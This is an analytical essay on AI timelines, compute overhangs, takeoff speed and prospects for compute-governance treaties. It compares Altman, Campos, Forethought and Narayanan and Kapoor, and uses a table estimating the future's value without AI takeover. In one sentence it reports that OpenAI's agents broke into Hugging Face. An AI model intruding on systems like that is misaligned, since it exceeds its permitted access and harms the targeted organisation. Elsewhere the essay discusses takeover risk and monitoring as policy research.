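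They expected coordination to be easiest early on. In 2023 there were only a handful of leading developers, all Western, and most acknowledged that AI could be very dangerous. Training needed so much compute that everyone could see who was doing it. Later there would be more developers, some of them Chinese and some perhaps less cautious.

They also argue that a month during takeoff is worth more than a month before it. Safety researchers could experiment on very powerful systems, and regulators, who tend to respond to events, would know what they were regulating. Suppose that developing AI faster brings AGI forward by twelve months but makes takeoff six months longer. That is a good trade if a month during takeoff is worth more than two months before it.

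For a compute agreement, this argument is stronger than it first appears. If governments won't want limits until takeoff has begun, the time they have to agree depends only on how long takeoff lasts. But preparation has to happen before takeoff. A government that gave up a year of that earlier time might lose the year in which engineers would have built the monitoring devices.

Events since 2023 give the coordination claim mixed support. Six American companies agreed to the White House accord within weeks, and fifty companies would probably have taken longer. But the accord is voluntary, and the leading developers are no longer all Western.

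OpenAI's conduct may have made coordination harder. In a LessWrong discussion of Sam Altman's essay *Planning for AGI and beyond*, one reader wrote that releasing ChatGPT had shortened timelines and intensified the race. Others suspected that Altman had found a justification for something he wanted to do anyway. But another commenter pointed out that the company had delayed GPT-4 partly to avoid accelerating the race.

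A reply to Hadshar and Lintz makes a more basic objection, that nobody can choose a slow takeoff. Companies can build AGI sooner, but the speed of progress afterwards depends mostly on the technology. If AI can improve itself rapidly on existing chips, a company that hurried to build AGI would have shortened timelines without getting a slower takeoff.

### What is a compute overhang?

A compute overhang exists when more chips are available than AI developers are currently using. AI can improve suddenly once developers start using the spare chips.

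A ban on large training runs is the clearest way to create a compute overhang, in which developers have enough unused computing power to make a sudden jump in scale. Suppose governments stop such runs for two years while the world's stock of AI chips keeps tripling annually, as it did in 2025. The first run after the ban could be nine times as large as the last one before it. If researchers had also made training three times as efficient each year, the new run would achieve what would have taken 81 times the compute of the last run using pre-ban methods. Developers would normally have made those gains in several steps, giving governments time to react to each.

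This is an argument against halting training while chip production continues. Governments could avoid most of the overhang by limiting production too. One reader of Hadshar and Lintz thought chip factories would be easier to restrain than software developers, since manufacturing depends on a fragile supply chain and a few companies could slow it for everyone. Hadshar and Lintz say that one of the most important questions for their argument is whether it is feasible to slow AI without adding to the overhang.

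Altman's critics on LessWrong also found that people used "overhang" to mean different things. If it means chips that pile up during a delay, reaching AGI early does reduce the overhang. But it can also mean how much more compute developers could buy when they discover how to build AGI. In that sense, the overhang would be larger if AGI came very early, because companies would still have plenty of room to increase their spending.

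Spending on chips has grown sharply since Altman's essay. Nvidia's data-centre revenue rose from $15 billion in the financial year that ended a month before he published it to $115 billion two years later. Developers have used most of these chips as soon as they could get them, so there is no large idle stock. But a chip in use can still be part of an overhang if its owner can switch it to another use. Only about a tenth of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went into final training runs, and the company could have moved some of the rest to them.

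Inference chips, which serve customers, may matter even more. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's could run the equivalent of 20 million AI researchers. The company's total compute grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025. If its inference chips grew at the same rate, they could have run only about 1.25 million of the same AI researchers two years earlier. A takeoff that began then would probably have been slower.

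Altman therefore seems to have been right that a later start means more available compute. But that is a reason to prefer short timelines only if chip stocks grow regardless of what AI companies do, and his company, OpenAI, has pushed them up. The Wall Street Journal reported in February 2024 that he was seeking as much as $7 trillion for chip manufacturing and related projects. In January 2025, OpenAI and its partners announced plans to invest up to $500 billion in data centres over four years.

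*Sam Altman's chip ambitions undercut OpenAI's safety*, an essay from February 2024, argues that these ambitions contradict his stated strategy. Someone who feared an overhang would want AGI research to advance without a rapid increase in chips. In a LessWrong discussion of the essay, a defender suggested that anything that speeds up progress now makes takeoff slower. Another participant replied that this would be true only if takeoff had a fixed end date, so that starting earlier left more time. More chips could also bring the end forward.

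As of December 2026, the argument for hurrying AI development is weaker than it was in 2023. Even if AGI arrived next year, it would have access to a vast number of chips. Hurrying might bring AGI before the stock grows even larger by 2030, but the period when chips were scarce enough to ensure a slow takeoff has probably passed, if it ever existed.

### Few companies, but slow governments

Siméon Campos argued on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2022 that AI strategy should depend on whether AGI comes before or after 2030. He gave each claim a percentage to show how confident he was that it fitted one period better than the other. Delaney recommends the post in *What timelines to act on* as one of the main earlier treatments of the subject.

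He was 85 percent confident that an early AGI was more likely to come from an organisation already trying to build it, which meant fewer than 15 companies. He was 60 percent confident that compute would still be centralised, so governments or campaigners could work through a few suppliers, for example by getting safety mechanisms built into chips. After 2030 he expected more developers and chip suppliers, and he expected governments to be in the race too. He also thought China was more likely to lead after 2030, though he gave it only about a 35 percent chance of catching up by 2035.

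Campos was 70 percent confident that national policy would have no strong positive effect by 2030, because that would require a major shift in public opinion, which would probably take more than seven years. He recommended persuading companies to take safety seriously. With less confidence, he also advised against publicising the risk widely, because doing so might draw governments into the race.

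These two parts of his argument are in tension. A reader replied that compute regulation probably requires government power, and that it takes time even when few companies make chips. Engineers have to develop hardware mechanisms, governments have to adopt them, and the new chips then need several years to make up most of the world's compute. If timelines are short, advanced AI would arrive before all this was done.

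Campos accepted this for anything that requires new hardware but thought governments could monitor large training runs without new hardware. He also thought international coordination, unlike passing national laws, might need only a few people in each government. He was probably right about monitoring, since inspectors could visit known data centres within weeks if governments let them in.

The objection still applies to methods that would make an agreement less intrusive. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) lists unsolved engineering problems, including protection against tampering by states and against leaks of the chip owner's secrets. Even if governments began work on secure new chips in January 2027, the chips would not replace most old ones before 2030, Campos's dividing line.

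His forecast about governments has partly held up. By December 2026, no country had adopted the kind of rule he had in mind, such as forcing companies to isolate their best models from outside networks during training. But public opinion has become a political force much sooner than he expected. Another reader had told him that states would take charge as AI became more powerful, as they had with cyber weapons, which private contractors often develop under government direction. The export controls on Anthropic's models in June 2026 fit that prediction better than his.

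Long timelines also pose a problem, because cheaper training gradually undermines compute limits. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Lennart Heim on the compute governance era*, the host suggests that training a dangerous model on a home computer might be only a decade or two away.

How much a later date hurts governance depends on why dangerous AI is late. If it's late because it needs enormous training runs, inspectors could find those runs fairly easily. If it's late because researchers are missing an idea, a modest cluster might be enough once somebody has the idea. For example, if methods improve 3x a year, a hidden cluster that can perform 10^24 FLOP could train a model that first needed 10^28 FLOP after 8.4 years, but one that first needed 10^25 FLOP after 2.1 years.

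### Three dates from Forethought

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), by William MacAskill and Mia Taylor, is a rough research note on where people who want AI to go well should direct their money and effort. It compares three dates for the full automation of AI research. Much of its reasoning is relevant to treaties, though it does not study them.

If automation comes by the end of 2027, a leading American company will very likely achieve it. Governments would still have adopted little AI, and there would still be no binding international agreements on the most powerful systems. AI software could then improve very quickly, and one company or government might gain a lead that nobody could challenge.

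If superintelligence comes by the end of 2035, the US will probably still lead, but China could be ahead, especially if it makes its own advanced chips. Officials and companies would have had about a decade to get used to AI at today's level or better. If superintelligence comes by the end of 2045, the two countries would be about equally likely to lead. In July, Axios' *First look* (2026) reported the AI Futures Project's proposal to delay superintelligence to 2040, which falls between those dates.

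Forethought expects a later takeoff to be slower, while Altman expects it to be faster. AI could accelerate its own progress by improving software, designing better chips or building more chip factories. Software improves fastest and is probably easiest to automate, so an early takeoff would come mainly from better software, while a later one would depend more on new chip factories. Also, if each improvement in AI is hard to achieve, the takeoff would both start later and last longer.

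A slower takeoff would give institutions more warning and more chance to use AI that people could still control. MacAskill and Taylor think this would help most with dangers that nearly everyone wants to avoid. The extra years beforehand would bring scientific progress and a better understanding of the problem, but they would also leave more time in which people could misuse AI to build biological weapons or great powers could go to war.

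The risk of war could be greatest at intermediate takeoff speeds, when a rival has enough time to attack but not enough to negotiate. In a very fast takeoff, one side might win before the other noticed a reason to fight, while a very slow one would give governments more time to set up treaties.

### Is the future worth more in 2035?

MacAskill and Taylor measure leverage, which is how much good a given effort does if a particular timeline turns out to be true. For work against an AI takeover, they define it as

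reduction in takeover risk × value of the future without a takeover

Cutting the risk by one percentage point is therefore worth more if the future is likely to go well afterwards. To estimate that value, each author guessed the chances of avoiding four kinds of failure and multiplied them together.

| Chance, assuming no AI takeover | 2027: Taylor, MacAskill | 2035: Taylor, MacAskill | 2045: Taylor, MacAskill |
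|---|---|---|---|
| Power is not in the hands of fewer than 20 people | 76%, 80.1% | 80%, 86.5% | 75%, 80.1% |
| No other catastrophe | 97%, 98.5% | 96%, 97% | 95%, 95.5% |
| People with good enough values have power | 57%, 16% | 65%, 19.5% | 55%, 13.7% |
| They think well and bargain well with others | 50%, 34.5% | 55%, 41.6% | 40%, 40.1% |
| Product | 0.21, 0.044 | 0.27, 0.068 | 0.16, 0.042 |

Forethought concludes from these guesses that the future is worth about 30 to 50 percent more if automation comes in 2035 than in 2027, and 55 to 90 percent more than if it comes in 2045. Short timelines are worse than the 2035 case mainly because a few people are more likely to seize power, and long ones because authoritarian governments such as China's are likely to have more influence.

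The upper end of the second range is wrong because the note gives Taylor's product for 2045 as 0.14, when her four figures multiply to almost 0.16. With that corrected and MacAskill's figures multiplied again, the future is worth about 60 to 75 percent more in the 2035 scenario than in the 2045 one.

The arithmetic is correct, but the inputs are guesses that may not be reliable. MacAskill and Taylor differ almost fivefold on the value of the future in 2027, mostly because Taylor gives a 57 percent chance that people with good enough values will have power and MacAskill gives 16 percent. More than half of the gap between Taylor's estimates for 2035 and 2045 comes from the last of the four factors, which one of them felt particularly unsure about. They say they could easily have ranked 2027 highest if they had made the estimates on another day, and they consider the method more important than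 the numbers.

The numbers also don't show when governments would find it easiest to agree. They leave out the chance of a treaty, and a change that lowers the value of the future by the authors' standards could still make an agreement easier. MacAskill puts the chance that the US would beat China to AGI at 95 percent in the 2027 scenario, 80 percent in the 2035 scenario and 50 percent in the 2045 scenario. In the earlier bargaining example, a country would accept an equal split only if its chance of winning was at most 62.5 percent. On MacAskill's odds, the US would reject an equal split in 2027 and 2035 but accept one in 2045.

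The note's practical advice also depends on who is acting. Forethought thinks researchers and policymakers who can work on takeover risk immediately may have the most effect if timelines are short. Funders would do better to plan for about 2035, since new organisations need time to grow before they can spend large sums well. For work on making the future better if humans keep control, it tentatively favours planning for timelines longer than ten years.

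### Narayanan and Kapoor reject the premise

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, doubt that there will be a sudden transition to plan for. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed society profoundly but over decades. A new method has to become a useful product, people have to adopt it, and organisations have to change how they work. Factory owners needed about forty years to benefit fully from electric power, because they had to redesign their buildings and production methods around it.

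On this view, a jump in a model's abilities doesn't cause an equal jump in its effects. Hospitals, banks and governments adopt AI slowly where mistakes are dangerous, partly because existing rules require them to. Regulators can learn from early uses and adjust. The date of AGI matters little, since a system can pass some test without anything decisive happening.

Narayanan and Kapoor also oppose trying to restrict powerful AI to a few organisations. They think such limits would be very hard to enforce as knowledge spreads and training gets cheaper, and would make society dependent on a few companies whose failure could affect everyone. They would rather make society resilient, for example with stronger cyber defences, and gather better evidence through measures such as incident reporting. Their approach is compatible with reporting rules but not with a cap on training.

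Narayanan and Kapoor's account matches the slow adoption of AI by governments. It fits AI companies less well, because they can use their own models for research, as Anthropic has done, without waiting for hospitals or banks to adopt them. OpenAI's agents were also able to break into Hugging Face without Hugging Face adopting them first. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that defenders can use the same tools as attackers, and that research still depends on slow real-world experiments, which is also the main argument against a software intelligence explosion.

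### What do they actually disagree about?

The sharpest factual dispute is whether early AGI would make takeoff slower, as Altman expects, or faster, as Forethought does. The answer depends largely on whether automated researchers would have to wait for chips to run experiments, which nobody has settled. If they would, AGI that arrived while chips were scarce would improve slowly; otherwise, it could improve quickly despite the scarcity.

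The parties also disagree about whether control over AI is becoming more concentrated. Campos, Hadshar and Lintz all expected more competitors over time. So far, five American companies have increased their share of the world's AI compute, while Chinese developers have come close to matching the best American models. An agreement among companies might therefore be harder to reach than in 2023, even though inspectors could still find most of the chips in a few companies' data centres.

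Campos expected little from governments before 2030, MacAskill and Taylor expect them to be better prepared by 2035, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect steady adaptation. American politics in 2026 suggests that officials can react within weeks but rarely pass binding laws that quickly. This evidence is too limited to show what they would do with another ten years.

Some of the apparent disagreement comes from comparing different things.

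| Position | What is short or long | What would be easier or better |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom (2014) | The takeoff itself | Adapting institutions and negotiating treaties |
| Campos (2022) | The wait for AGI, divided at 2030 | Influencing a few companies and chip suppliers |
| Altman (2023) | The wait for AGI, with no date | Coordination between leading developers |
| Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) | The spread of AI through society | Correcting rules as evidence arrives |
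| Forethought (2026) | The wait for automated AI research | The effect of each person's work on the long-term future |

Bostrom and Altman can both be right, because Bostrom's argument is about takeoff speed and Altman also wants a slow takeoff. Campos used "short" to mean AGI five to ten years after he wrote, which overlaps with Forethought's "medium" scenario, almost ten years away when it was published. Two people who agree on every fact could still seem to disagree about whether short timelines help if one uses "short" to mean ten years and the other uses it to mean two.

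"Easier" is also ambiguous. A few chief executives can agree on voluntary audits more quickly than two governments can ratify a treaty, so short timelines might make the audits easier to arrange and the treaty impossible. A chip register is easier to compile while there are fewer chips, but easier to pass into law once the public is worried.

Governments have to choose a policy without knowing which timeline they are on. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord argues that the evidence is too weak to pin down a date and that people should plan for a wide range of dates. Delaney agrees, but thinks different people should concentrate on different dates. He expects work on US government policy to matter on almost any timeline, and work on policy in China and middle powers to matter more if AGI is further away.
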